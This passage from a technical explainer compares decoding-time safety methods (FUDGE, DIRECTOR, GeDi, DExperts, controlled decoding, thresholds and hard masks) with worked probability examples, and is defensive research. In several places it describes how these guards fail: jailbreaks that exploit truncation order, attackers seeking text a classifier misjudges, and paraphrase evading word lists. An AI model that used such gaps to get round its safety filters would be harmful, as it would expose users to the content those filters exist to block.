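The left side is smallest when q = g. In the example, the minimum is log(1/0.702), or about 0.35. Removing A and rescaling the other three tokens raises the left side only to about 0.47, whereas the criterion behind averaging becomes infinite with the same removal.

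### Generator times classifier as Bayes' rule

Multiplying a generator by a classifier has a justification of its own, which does not depend on treating them as two experts. Let h be the prompt and the text so far, and let r = 1 mean that the finished response is safe. The generator supplies p(v) = P(v | h). An accurate classifier supplies the prefix value after adding v, c(v) = P(r = 1 | h, v). Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the next token among responses that end safely:

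P(v | h, r = 1) = P(v | h) × P(r = 1 | h, v) / P(r = 1 | h) = p(v)c(v) / Z.

The denominator is Z because summing p(v)c(v) over all tokens gives the overall chance that the response will be safe. Z is therefore the prefix value before the token is chosen. In the example Z is 0.400, so the generator on its own would finish safely about 40 per cent of the time.

Here the generator acts as the prior and the classifier as the evidence. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this type of procedure supra-Bayesian and contrasts it with the linear opinion pool. In a supra-Bayesian procedure, the decision maker treats other people's opinions as data and updates on them instead of averaging them with its own.

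The derivation also explains why A keeps 3 per cent. The classifier estimates that 2 per cent of responses that continue with A turn out safe, perhaps because the model changes course. Since A is so common, these make up 3 per cent of all safe responses. That is the correct probability for A if the rest of the response is going to be safe. If the generator instead finishes alone after this one correction, 98 per cent of the responses that begin with A end in harm. With the smaller risks after B and C included, the total risk is about 5.9 per cent, down from 60. Sampling only safe responses requires correcting every later token as well.

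The squared score c(v)² is the probability that two completions, written independently by the generator after v, would both be safe. The column p × c² is therefore the distribution of the next token given that both would be safe. This stricter condition reduces A's probability to about 0.0006. Hinton similarly notes that giving an expert a weight of 100 is equivalent to having 100 copies of it with their hidden variables tied together.

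Each additional unit of weight divides A's probability relative to B's by 49, the ratio of their scores, so a weight of about 3.7 brings A's probability below one in a million. Even with a perfect expert, averaging could do that only by giving the generator almost no weight.

Raising the weight amplifies the classifier's mistakes at the same rate as its correct judgments. If it wrongly scores a harmless token 0.5, that token loses about half its probability relative to B at a weight of 1, and about 92 per cent at 3.7. A's probability also stays above zero at every finite weight.

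### Pooling before or after new evidence

Researchers who study opinion pooling judge rules by axioms, which are properties one might want any rule to have. The axiom most favourable to multiplication is external Bayesianity. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) define it in *Opinion Pooling*: when a group learns a fact, it should reach the same result whether its members update their opinions before pooling them or pool them first and then update the pooled opinion.

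In a decoder, the new fact might be that the next token must come from an allowed set, as with truncation. Suppose only A and B are allowed. Truncating the generator and the safe expert separately gives A probabilities of 0.706 and 0.020, which average to 0.363. Averaging first and then truncating gives A a probability of 0.449. Anyone using linear mixing therefore has to choose which step comes first, and the choice changes the risk.

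With the geometric mean, A has a probability of 0.180 in either order. Truncation multiplies each pᵢ(v) by 1 or 0 and divides it by the probability of the allowed set. Each divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels when the product is normalised.

Linear pooling almost always fails this test. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Madansky for two people with positive weights. Either order gives the same pooled probability for an event only if the two people already agree on the probability of the new fact or on the event's probability given that fact.

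They doubt, however, that failing the test is very damaging, and give an example. Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses. Daniel thought it very likely that Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then read that Sugar won. Daniel's record is now better, so his opinion about today's race should arguably get more weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same. Linear pooling can give him more weight if each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the news and the weights are then rescaled. With this change, updating before pooling again gives the same result as updating after pooling. The weights in a response-level mixture change by the same rule.

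That reply is somewhat persuasive for forecasting but weak for a decoder, where the changing weights favour a generator that is already writing harmful text. Fixed exponents avoid this problem, whether or not they suit racetrack forecasts.

### Evidence counted twice

Whether the weights should sum to one depends on how much the components' evidence overlaps. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97 per cent confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 per cent confident. Averaging the two gives 96.5 per cent, so the first doctor would become less confident after hearing a colleague agree, which seems wrong. Multiplying the two opinions and rescaling gives 99.9 per cent. That figure is sensible if the doctors examined different evidence, but far too high if both read the same chart, because the second opinion then adds nothing.

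Neyman describes the same danger with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1 per cent of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of having the disease to about 1 per cent. A second, independent positive would raise it to about 9 per cent. But if the second test tends to fail whenever the first one fails, the two are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the estimate too high.

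Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, show that multiplication gives the exact overall answer if the sources' data are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one source's data carry no information about another's. Anything the sources share must be counted only once, so if they all started from a common prior, the calculation must divide that prior out of every source but one. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* instead models the dependence explicitly, which takes more work.

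Two language models have both learned which words fit the context, so multiplying their probabilities counts that knowledge twice. Suppose that both give a common word a probability of 0.50 and an unfamiliar but correct surname 0.01. Each model prefers the common word by 50 to 1. Their plain product prefers it by 2,500 to 1, although the second model added no new information about either word. Rare, correct words can therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. Geometric averaging keeps the ratio at 50 to 1 but also weakens the expert's penalty on A, so A ends at 0.110 instead of 0.030. Another remedy is to divide by a third model with the same knowledge of language, as when a decoder uses an expert and an anti-expert together.

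This objection largely doesn't apply to a classifier. The classifier estimates whether the response will be safe, not whether a token is good English, so the Bayes derivation counts each kind of information once. Applying the same classifier to two language models before multiplying them would bring the problem back, because the product would include the classifier's score squared.

### Power means: from the average to the minimum

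The average and the geometric mean belong to one family, the power means. For an exponent r other than zero,

Mᵣ(v) = (w₁p₁(v)^r + … + wₙpₙ(v)^r)^(1/r),

with weights that sum to one. An exponent of 1 gives the mixture. As r approaches zero, the formula approaches the weighted geometric mean. As r goes to minus infinity, it approaches the smallest of the components' probabilities. Every member except the mixture generally needs rescaling afterwards. Razafindralambo and colleagues treat r as a measure of optimism, since larger values favour the larger inputs. The table applies the family to the generator and the safe expert at equal weights.

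| Exponent | Mean | Z | Probability of A after rescaling | Preserves a zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic (mixture) | 1 | 0.305 | no |
| 1/2 | between the two | 0.851 | 0.225 | no |
| 0 | geometric | 0.702 | 0.110 | yes |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.582 | 0.034 | yes |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.410 | 0.024 | yes |

The plain product is not in this family, because its weights sum to 2. In this example it is 0.030, which is between the harmonic mean and the minimum.

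The dividing line for preserving a zero is r = 0, and a single term of the sum is enough to prove it. For positive r, dropping the other terms gives

Mᵣ(v) ≥ wᵢ^(1/r) pᵢ(v).

This generalises the lower bound for mixtures. As long as one component gives the token a positive probability, the mean is positive, whatever the others do. For negative r, the outer power 1/r reverses the inequality:

Mᵣ(v) ≤ wᵢ^(1/r) pᵢ(v).

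As pᵢ(v) shrinks to zero, so does the mean. The harmonic mean of two components, for example, is at most twice the smaller one. The geometric mean also goes to zero, but more slowly. With two equally weighted components, dividing one component's probability by 100 divides the mean by only 10.

The change at r = 0 is gradual in practice. If a perfect expert gave A exactly zero and the generator gave it 0.60, the combined value before rescaling would be 0.30 at r = 1 and 0.15 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.1 it would be about 0.0006, which is much closer to a veto than to an ordinary average.

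Negative exponents can reduce predictive quality. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that their guarantee for the equal-weight mixture, a log-probability never below the components' average, holds for every exponent from 0 to 1. They construct counterexamples outside that range. For negative exponents, the guarantee fails where the components strongly disagree, which is where a safety component matters. The geometric mean is therefore the only member of the family that both preserves zeros and keeps this guarantee. In their experiments with ensembles of image and text classifiers, the best exponent was close to the range from 0 to 1.

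Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors face a similar choice. Koliander and colleagues report that log-linear pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, while linear pooling is more sensitive to false alarms (clutter). If one sensor misses a real aircraft, multiplying can remove the aircraft from the combined result, whereas averaging can keep a false alarm that only one sensor reported. In decoding, A is like the false alarm, and a harmless token that the classifier underrates is like the missed aircraft. A developer who multiplies therefore accepts that more harmless tokens will be wrongly suppressed.

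### How normalising can raise a harmful token

Multiplication handles Neyman's monster example much better than averaging. The product puts 99.8 per cent on the third bed, the only one that neither expert has nearly ruled out. But the product can also put most of the probability on a harmful token, if it is the only token to which neither the language model nor the safety classifier gives a very low probability.

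Suppose two models assign probabilities to a harmful token H and two tokens that each begin a refusal. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01, while the expert, trained on differently worded refusals, gives 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. Both models put most of their probability on refusing, but the products are 0.0200, 0.0079 and 0.0089, and after division by their sum H has a probability of 0.54. Averaging would have given it 0.15. Multiplying favors H because each model gives a very low probability to the other's preferred refusal, while neither gives H a probability that low.

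This violates an axiom that Elkin and Pettigrew call boundedness, which requires a pooled probability to lie between the lowest and highest individual ones. A mixture always satisfies it, but products and geometric means can violate it because Z depends on the probabilities the components assign to every other outcome. The result also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the two refusals counted as a single outcome, the models would assign it 0.80 and 0.90, and the product would give H only 0.027.

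A classifier avoids the disagreement over wording because it can score both refusals highly. But a low score still doesn't rule an output out. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.01, and its only rival has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.005. The products are 0.0090 and 0.0005, so Z is 0.0095 and A's final probability is about 0.95. The classifier has made A more probable despite rating it 99 per cent likely to end in harm.

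Only the ratios between scores affect the result, so a classifier that scored every token 0.01 would leave the generator's distribution unchanged. In this two-token case, A's score is twice its rival's, so A becomes more likely even though both scores are very low. This is correct under Bayes' rule, because most of the rare safe responses begin with A. But the resulting distribution doesn't show that the system would do better not to answer. If the generator finishes the response alone after this step, the risk is 99 per cent, almost the same as before.

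How much protection does a low score give, then? If every weight is 1 and every component's value is at most 1, multiplying by the other components cannot increase the smallest value. Before normalisation, the product for v is therefore at most the smallest fᵢ(v), and dividing by Z gives

P(v) ≤ min fᵢ(v) / Z.

For the generator and classifier in the running example, the bound on A is 0.02/0.400 = 0.05, not far above the actual 0.030. In the two-token case, the bound is 0.01/0.0095, which exceeds 1 and so doesn't rule out any probability. The bound is informative only when Z is larger than the smallest component value.

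Hinton values a small Z because, by the identity given earlier, the geometric mean's divergence from the true distribution is lower than the experts' average divergence by log(1/Z). Combining very different experts therefore helps, since they make Z small. But a small Z is a problem for a safety guarantee, because the decoder scales up all the probability that remains after multiplication, including any on harmful outputs.

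A single acceptable alternative can keep Z from becoming very small, because Z is at least p(v)c(v) for every token v. If the generator gives a refusal a probability of 0.05 and the classifier scores it 1, then Z is at least 0.05, and a harmful token scored 0.001 can have a final probability of at most 0.02. In the two-token case, moving 0.01 of the generator's probability from A to a refusal scored 1 would cut A's final probability from 0.95 to 0.46. An attack that drives the refusal's probability towards zero removes this protection, and the classifier cannot restore it, because even a score of 1 leaves the generator's small probability unchanged. The decoder computes Z at every step, so it could return nothing when Z is very low instead of normalising.

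## What generator–classifier designs do to an unsafe token

The published designs that multiply a generator by a safety signal share one formula,

P(v) = p(v) m(v) / Z.

Generator–classifier designs differ in the multiplier m(v) and in how they train the model that supplies it. For an unsafe token a and a safe token b, the normalizing constant Z cancels, so a design multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, p(a)/p(b), by m(a)/m(b). How far it can suppress the unsafe token therefore depends on how small m(a)/m(b) can get. The unsafe token's probability reaches exactly zero only if m(a) is zero or a separate step removes the token.

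The main designs date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers mostly tested them on small models with little or no safety training. The test scores are now outdated, but the formulas still matter because methods tested in 2026 use one of them.

### FUDGE: a classifier of the future

FUDGE uses the classifier's own probability as the multiplier, so m(v) = c(v), the simplest choice. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and give each fragment the label of the finished text. The classifier thus learns to predict the finished text's label from its opening tokens. In a poetry test, FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable of a line. After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

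The lowest factor FUDGE can apply to a token is the lowest probability its classifier returns. A factor of exactly zero would block the token, but a classifier that ends in a sigmoid never returns zero. To save computation, FUDGE considers only the generator's 200 most probable tokens at each step and gives every other token probability zero. This cutoff depends on the generator's ranking, not on the classifier, so it can remove harmless tokens and keep harmful ones.

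Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot fully guarantee the desired attribute, both because the classifier is an approximation and because of the limit of 200. Their poetry test gives an idea of the gap, since a program can check the result. Given the first line of each of 154 Shakespeare couplets, the system had to write a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. It used three classifiers, one per requirement, and multiplied all their probabilities into the generator's. FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned model and never for the unmodified generator. (Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 per cent of the time, so the checker was narrow.)

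Yang and Klein acknowledge in a footnote that an older poetry program, which forbids any word that breaks the metre or rhyme, could have succeeded every time. It could do so because each word can be checked against those rules as it is chosen, which isn't possible for attributes such as topic and formality, or for most kinds of harm. For example, a recipe for poison can consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own.

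### DIRECTOR: one network with two heads

Running a separate classifier on each candidate token is slow, which is why FUDGE limits the candidates. DIRECTOR removes that limit with its two heads. Both read the hidden state of one shared core, a transformer: the language-model head gives the distribution p, and the classifier head gives every vocabulary token its own score c(v). The decoder combines them as

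P(v) = p(v) c(v)^γ / Z,

where the developer chooses the exponent γ (gamma). At γ = 0 the classifier has no effect.

Arora and colleagues train the network by alternating batches of ordinary text, which teach the language-model head, with batches of text labelled as desirable or undesirable, which teach the classifier head. Both kinds of batch also update the shared core. When they froze the core and trained only the classifier head, the share of replies that a safety classifier accepted in their main test dropped from 90.3 to 77.5 per cent. However, training the shared core on both kinds of batch sometimes made the language-model head slightly worse at predicting text.

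A labelled text contains only one token at each position, so only that token's sigmoid receives a training signal there. The sigmoids for all the other tokens in the vocabulary receive none and could take any value. Arora and colleagues therefore tried a regulariser, an extra training penalty that pulls the unlabelled scores towards 0.5, which favours neither class.

The lowest factor is a sigmoid raised to the power γ. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, but at a logit of −10 it is about 0.000045. With γ = 5, the setting Arora and colleagues chose for their safety model, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻²². In practice, a decoder would never draw such a token, although its probability is still not zero.

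That tiny factor applies only to tokens the classifier has learned to recognise as unsafe. Suppose the harmful token A in the running example was never labelled in a similar context, so its score stays at 0.5 instead of 0.02. At γ = 5 the multiplier is 1/32, and A ends up with a probability of about 5 per cent, compared with about 6 in a billion if its score were correct.

For the safety test, Arora and colleagues had a chatbot with 400 million parameters reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. The unmodified chatbot tended to give toxic replies. The researchers evaluated the replies with a safety classifier and separately measured how closely each system's replies in ordinary conversation matched human ones.

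| Method | Replies judged safe | Match with human replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 0.607 | 0.159 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Reranking | 0.746 | 0.153 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.903 | 0.156 |
| DIRECTOR with the regulariser | 0.933 | 0.158 |

Reranking means generating several complete replies and picking the one a classifier scores highest. FUDGE may have done poorly partly because the setup let it rescore only the ten most likely tokens at each step. If all ten lead to an insult, reweighting them will not avoid one.

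Human ratings were less favorable. Judges rated 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies as safe, compared with 54 of 150 from the unmodified chatbot. DIRECTOR therefore made unsafe replies much less common but did not block them, since 43 of its replies (29%) were still unsafe.

The judges accepted 71 per cent of DIRECTOR's replies, whereas the safety classifier had accepted over 90 per cent. A likely reason is that the safety classifier had learned from the same safety data as DIRECTOR's classifier head, so the two could easily miss the same unsafe language. With γ = 5, words with very low scores would almost never have appeared, so most of the 43 unsafe replies probably consisted of words that the classifier head had scored too highly.

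### GeDi: a filter that follows the safety signal

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a different way to score the whole vocabulary with little compute. They fine-tuned one language model on comments that each began with a code marking them as toxic or non-toxic. The model then predicts the next token as a polite writer would when given the non-toxic code, and as an abusive writer would when given the toxic code.

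Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classifier. Let S be the probability that the model gives to the whole text so far, including the candidate token v, under the non-toxic code, and let U be its probability under the toxic code. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, the score is

c(v) = S^(k/t) / (S^(k/t) + U^(k/t)),

where t is the length of the text in tokens and k is a scale learned in training. The model needs only two passes to score every token.

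Krause and colleagues divide by the length because doing so made generation more robust for texts of different lengths. The division also weakens the classifier as a text goes on. The gap in log-odds between an abusive candidate and a polite one at token t is proportional to 1/t, so for the same pair of words it is one-tenth as large at token 100 as at token 10.

GeDi raises the score to the power 30, so m(v) = c(v)³⁰. The score is a ratio of positive numbers and can't be zero, but 0.02 to the power 30 is about 10⁻⁵¹. GeDi then applies a filter, which works in three steps:

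1. Rank the tokens by their class score and keep them from the top down until they hold at least 20 per cent of the reweighted probability.
2. Also keep every token whose score is above a threshold, usually 0.8.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest.

These zeros do come from the safety signal. In the running example, the safe tokens B and C and the nonsense token D all score above 0.8. A scores 0.02 and isn't needed to reach the 20 per cent, so its probability becomes exactly zero. Krause and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.97 for one model in their toxicity experiments. At that setting the filter would also delete C, a harmless token that scores 0.95.

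However, the first step always keeps at least one token, even if every option is unsafe. In the earlier two-token case, the harmful token has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.01, and its only rival has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.005. Both scores are well below the threshold. The harmful token ranks first and holds almost all the reweighted probability, so it meets the quota alone and the filter deletes the rival. The harmful token ends with a probability of 1, even though the classifier gives it a 99 per cent chance of being unsafe. GeDi's filter removes tokens that are worse than the best ones available, which is a weaker rule than removing all unsafe tokens.

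Annotators rated 100 samples from each model on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). Unmodified GPT-2 averaged 1.45, and two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. If the annotators used whole numbers, an average of 1.13 means that roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the ratings were above 1. Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so each toxic word was the one that ranked first after the reweighting and the filter, not the result of an unlucky random draw.

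### DExperts: dividing an expert by an anti-expert

DExperts also contrasts two language models, but it uses their ratio directly instead of turning it into a class probability. With s for the expert fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and u for the anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones,

P(v) = p(v) (s(v)/u(v))^α / Z.

For each token, the decoder subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the generator's logit. When both fine-tuned models give a common word similarly high probabilities, dividing one probability by the other gives a ratio near one, which avoids the double counting of a plain product.

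The probability u(v) can't exceed 1, so the ratio s(v)/u(v) is at least s(v), and the multiplier is at least s(v)^α, which a softmax keeps above zero. Suppose the anti-expert gives the four tokens of the running example u = (0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01). At α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, A's multiplier is about 0.00012, while B's is 100 and C's is 144. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 1.6 in a million. Most of A's reduction relative to B and C comes from its own low multiplier, and the boost to those safe tokens adds a further factor of 100 or more.

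In DExperts, only truncation gives a token zero probability. Liu and colleagues apply top-k or top-p to the generator's distribution before adding the experts' logits, so that the experts can't bring back improbable and possibly incoherent tokens. But this order can also stop the experts from suppressing a harmful token. If a jailbreak raises the generator's probability for a harmful token to 0.95, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only that token, which then has a probability of 1 whatever the experts' logits are. A refusal token is removed even if the experts would have multiplied its weight a hundredfold.

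Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt with each of several methods and scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
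|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only an anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts with large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Generating text with the non-toxic expert alone barely reduced toxicity, so most of the reduction comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models. Experts trained on a dataset containing only about 650 toxic comments still brought toxicity down to about GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 whose provider exposed only the 100 most probable tokens, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent.

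Still, one prompt in eight produced something toxic within 25 tries. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 0.55 per cent of single continuations would be toxic, and if the risk varies between prompts, the average must be higher. GeDi did worse in this test despite its filter, which can set token probabilities to zero but doesn't help much if the classifier picks the wrong tokens.

### Controlled decoding and the exponential tilt

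Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, arrive at a multiplier from a different starting point. They look for a next-token distribution q that has a high expected prefix value but stays close to the generator. With V(v) for the prefix value after adding v, and λ (lambda) for the importance of value relative to closeness, the task is to maximise

λ Σ q(v)V(v) − KL(q‖p).

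Let P(v) = p(v) exp(λV(v)) / Z. The expression then becomes log Z − KL(q‖P), where only the second term depends on q. That term is zero when q = P, so the best distribution is P, which is called the exponential tilt of the generator's distribution p.

The component to train is the prefix scorer, a network that estimates V. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train it. In one, which follows FUDGE, the generator generates complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from every partial response. They prove that this training moves the scorer towards the true prefix value if the responses come from the generator itself and some regularity conditions hold.

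The other, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The scorer learns to match the weighted average of its own scores one token later and, at the end of a response, the actual reward. CD-Q can therefore learn from stored texts that the generator didn't write, though it still needs the generator's probabilities to compute the averages.

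If V is the probability of a safe ending, it lies between 0 and 1, and this limits what the tilt can do. For an unsafe token a and a safe token b,

P(a)/P(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp(λ(V(a) − V(b))) ≥ p(a)/p(b) × exp(−λ).

The inequality holds because V(a) − V(b) is at least −1, which it reaches when a always ends in harm and b never does. So even with a perfect scorer, the tilt multiplies the odds of an unsafe token against a safe one by at least exp(−λ). FUDGE would rule out a token its classifier scored zero, because it multiplies the token's probability by the score, but the tilt turns that zero into a factor of exp(0), which is 1.

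The table shows the limit for the five settings of λ that Einbinder and colleagues tried in 2026. The third column gives the final probability of A, which starts at 0.60, if a perfect scorer gives A a value of 0 and every other token a value of 1. The last column, discussed below, concerns errors in the scorer.

| λ | Lowest relative factor, exp(−λ) | A's probability with a perfect scorer | Largest shift from errors of 0.1 |
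|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00007 | 0.46 |

At λ = 0.2, the harmful token A is still the most probable, even though the scorer rates it as certain to lead to harm. Reducing A's probability to one in a million would take a λ of about 14.

The limit doesn't apply to Mudgal and colleagues' experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, because the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability, which has no lower bound. The multiplier exp(λV) is then the geometric mean of the classifier's scores for the possible finished responses, raised to the power λ. Low scores can bring it close to zero, much as in DIRECTOR, but it stays above zero as long as the scores are positive.

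Even so, controlling each token with the tilt brought little improvement over the other methods in that experiment. Choosing among blocks of text worked better. The generator writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest prefix score. This doesn't rule out harm either, because the system keeps one continuation even if all K are unsafe. If each block independently had a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, all the blocks in a set of six would be unsafe about 5 per cent of the time.

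Einbinder and colleagues list Value Augmented Sampling and CARDS among the later methods that use this tilt or a close variant. They also retested controlled decoding on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4, when comparing it with a threshold rule. In one test, they ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2 on three sets of prompts and used a language model as the judge. The share of harmless responses rose from 84 to 90.5 per cent on the first set, from 76 to 79.5 on the second and from 86 to 88.5 on the third. The standard errors were between 2 and 3 points, so the last two gains could easily be noise. Based on the table, we would expect small gains, because a factor of 0.82 per token is a mild correction.

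### Why a larger exponent is no cure

We can strengthen each of these multipliers by raising γ, α or λ, or by raising FUDGE's classifier probability to a power. This would be enough in practice if the scores were always right, because a probability of 10⁻⁵¹ is effectively zero. But a larger exponent also magnifies errors in the scores, as in any weighted product.

The next table applies four designs to the running example, first with the classifier's correct score for A and then with a badly wrong score of 0.99. The controlled-decoding row treats the scores as prefix values.

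| Design | Multiplier | A's probability when A scores 0.02 | A's probability when A scores 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | c | 0.030 | 0.61 |
| DIRECTOR | c⁵ | 0.000000006 | 0.63 |
| Controlled decoding | exp(10c) | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| GeDi | c³⁰, then the filter | 0 | 0.72 |

The designs give A very different probabilities when the classifier scores it correctly, but with the mistaken score they all raise it above the generator's 0.60, and the design with the largest exponent raises it the most. An attacker who knows about the classifier will look for harmful text that it scores highly, and once they find it, a large exponent makes that text more likely to be generated.

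Such mistakes are common, because judging a response before it is finished is hard. Mudgal and colleagues checked how often their scorers agreed with people about which of two responses was better. On test data, the full reward model agreed 71 per cent of the time, and the two prefix scorers that learned from it agreed about 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The labels were noisy and covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so these figures don't measure how often a scorer misses something dangerous.

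Small scoring errors matter too. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if every estimated value is within η of the truth, the total variation distance between the tilt's distribution and the correct one is at most tanh(λη/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tokens. The last column of the λ table gives the bound for η = 0.1. Errors of that size can move at most 1 per cent of the probability at λ = 0.2, but up to 46 per cent at λ = 10. The scorer therefore has to be most accurate at the settings that suppress unsafe tokens strongly.

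A high exponent also harms ordinary writing. At GeDi's exponent of 30, a harmless word with a score of 0.90 loses 94 per cent of its probability relative to one with a score of 0.99, although both scores mean the text is very probably fine. The model can then easily choose a blander word over the one that fits the sentence. In Liu and colleagues' test, GeDi's perplexity was more than twice that of unmodified GPT-2. Arora and colleagues found that the quality of DIRECTOR's replies fell steadily as they raised γ during generation.

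One of Krause and colleagues' toxicity models sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. They think this happened because the classifier can't assign a high probability that a text is non-toxic until the text has ended, so ending early scored highest. They corrected this by giving the classifier a higher prior probability that the text was non-toxic. That raised all the scores, so they also had to raise the filter's threshold to keep it from letting toxic text through.

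The tilt also changes responses that didn't need changing, because it reweights the whole vocabulary at every step, whether or not the generator was about to write anything harmful. On prompts from one dataset, Einbinder and colleagues found that controlled decoding made the safe outputs less helpful and less similar to what the generator would have written. Raising λ to catch more harmful tokens worsens both effects on every harmless request.

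## Setting the probability to exactly zero

A decoder sets an output's probability to exactly zero by removing that output. It can replace a token's logit with minus infinity, withhold any text that matches a banned list, drop every token whose safety score falls below a threshold, or stop the response. Harmful text that these rules don't identify keeps its probability, and often gains some.

### Hard masks and banned words

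A hard mask sets the logit of each forbidden token to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. In the running example, masking the harmful token A leaves exponentials of about 250 for B, 149 for C and 1 for the nonsense token D. Their total is 400, so the probabilities are 0.625, 0.3725 and 0.0025. A's probability stays at zero at every temperature, and adding any finite amount to its logit doesn't change that.

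Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, list the tokens the model may use, rather than those to block, and penalise all the others. An infinite penalty makes this a hard mask. The method suits the multiple-choice tests they ran, where only a few answers make sense. They concede that it suits open-ended writing much less well, because nobody can list every acceptable token in advance.

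For ordinary conversation, a developer can more easily list what is forbidden than what is allowed, but the same word can be tokenized in several ways. A vocabulary may have separate tokens for "poison", "poison" with a space before it, and "Poison", and the model can also spell the word from fragments. Banning those fragments would block harmless words that contain them, so it is simpler to check the generated text for forbidden words.

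*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a text check that runs in a company's production code. Each rule names two patterns, such as the words "color" and "shape", and fires once both have appeared anywhere in the response. The system reads each chunk of text before releasing it and withholds the chunk that completes a rule. In all 101,653 test cases, which split texts into chunks in different ways, the check made the same decisions as a full rescan of the text after each chunk. It therefore very reliably sets the probability of releasing a listed pair of patterns to zero. Frost cautions that these results show the check follows its policy, not that the meaning of the released text is safe, and that the check doesn't resist paraphrase.

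Banning one output can make a paraphrase of it more likely. If C were another way of writing the same harmful instruction as A, removing A and rescaling would raise C's probability from 0.149 to 0.3725.

### A threshold on the safety score

A safety classifier can recognise harm in wording that nobody thought to list. The decoder then keeps a token only if its score reaches a threshold τ (tau):

P(v) = p(v) / Z if c(v) ≥ τ, and P(v) = 0 otherwise,

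where Z is the generator's total probability for the tokens that pass. The table applies three thresholds to the running example, in which the four tokens score 0.02, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99.

| Token | Generator p | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.96 | τ = 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (safe) | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.996 | 0 |
| C (safe) | 0.149 | 0.3725 | 0 | 0 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 1 |

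At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes A and keeps the generator's ratio between B and C. The score has no further effect on tokens that pass, so the filter doesn't distort the choice among safe words the way a large exponent does. At 0.985, only the nonsense token passes, and the decoder must output it. Above 0.99, no token passes, so Z is zero and the formula doesn't give a distribution.

### Value-filtered decoding

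The most developed version of this rule is value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026. Their score is V(v), the prefix value after adding token v, and they look for the distribution q that stays closest to the generator's without ever choosing a token below the threshold:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to q(v) = 0 whenever V(v) < τ.

The solution is the truncated distribution above, with V as the score. Call it p_τ. Every q that obeys the constraint satisfies

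KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_τ) + log(1/Z).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p_τ. In the example, the minimum after removing A is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92.

The filter tests each token separately, while the exponential tilt used in controlled decoding solves a similar problem with a looser constraint. With the tilt, only the average value has to reach the threshold, so a very unsafe token can stay in the distribution if safer ones compensate for it.

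### What follows if the values are exact

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never lowers expected safety. A prefix's value is an average of the values one token later, and removing everything below a threshold cannot lower an average. In the example, removing A raises the value from 0.40 to 0.969, even if the generator finishes the response without further filtering. The proof starts from finished responses, whose verdicts are fixed, and applies this argument backwards one token at a time.

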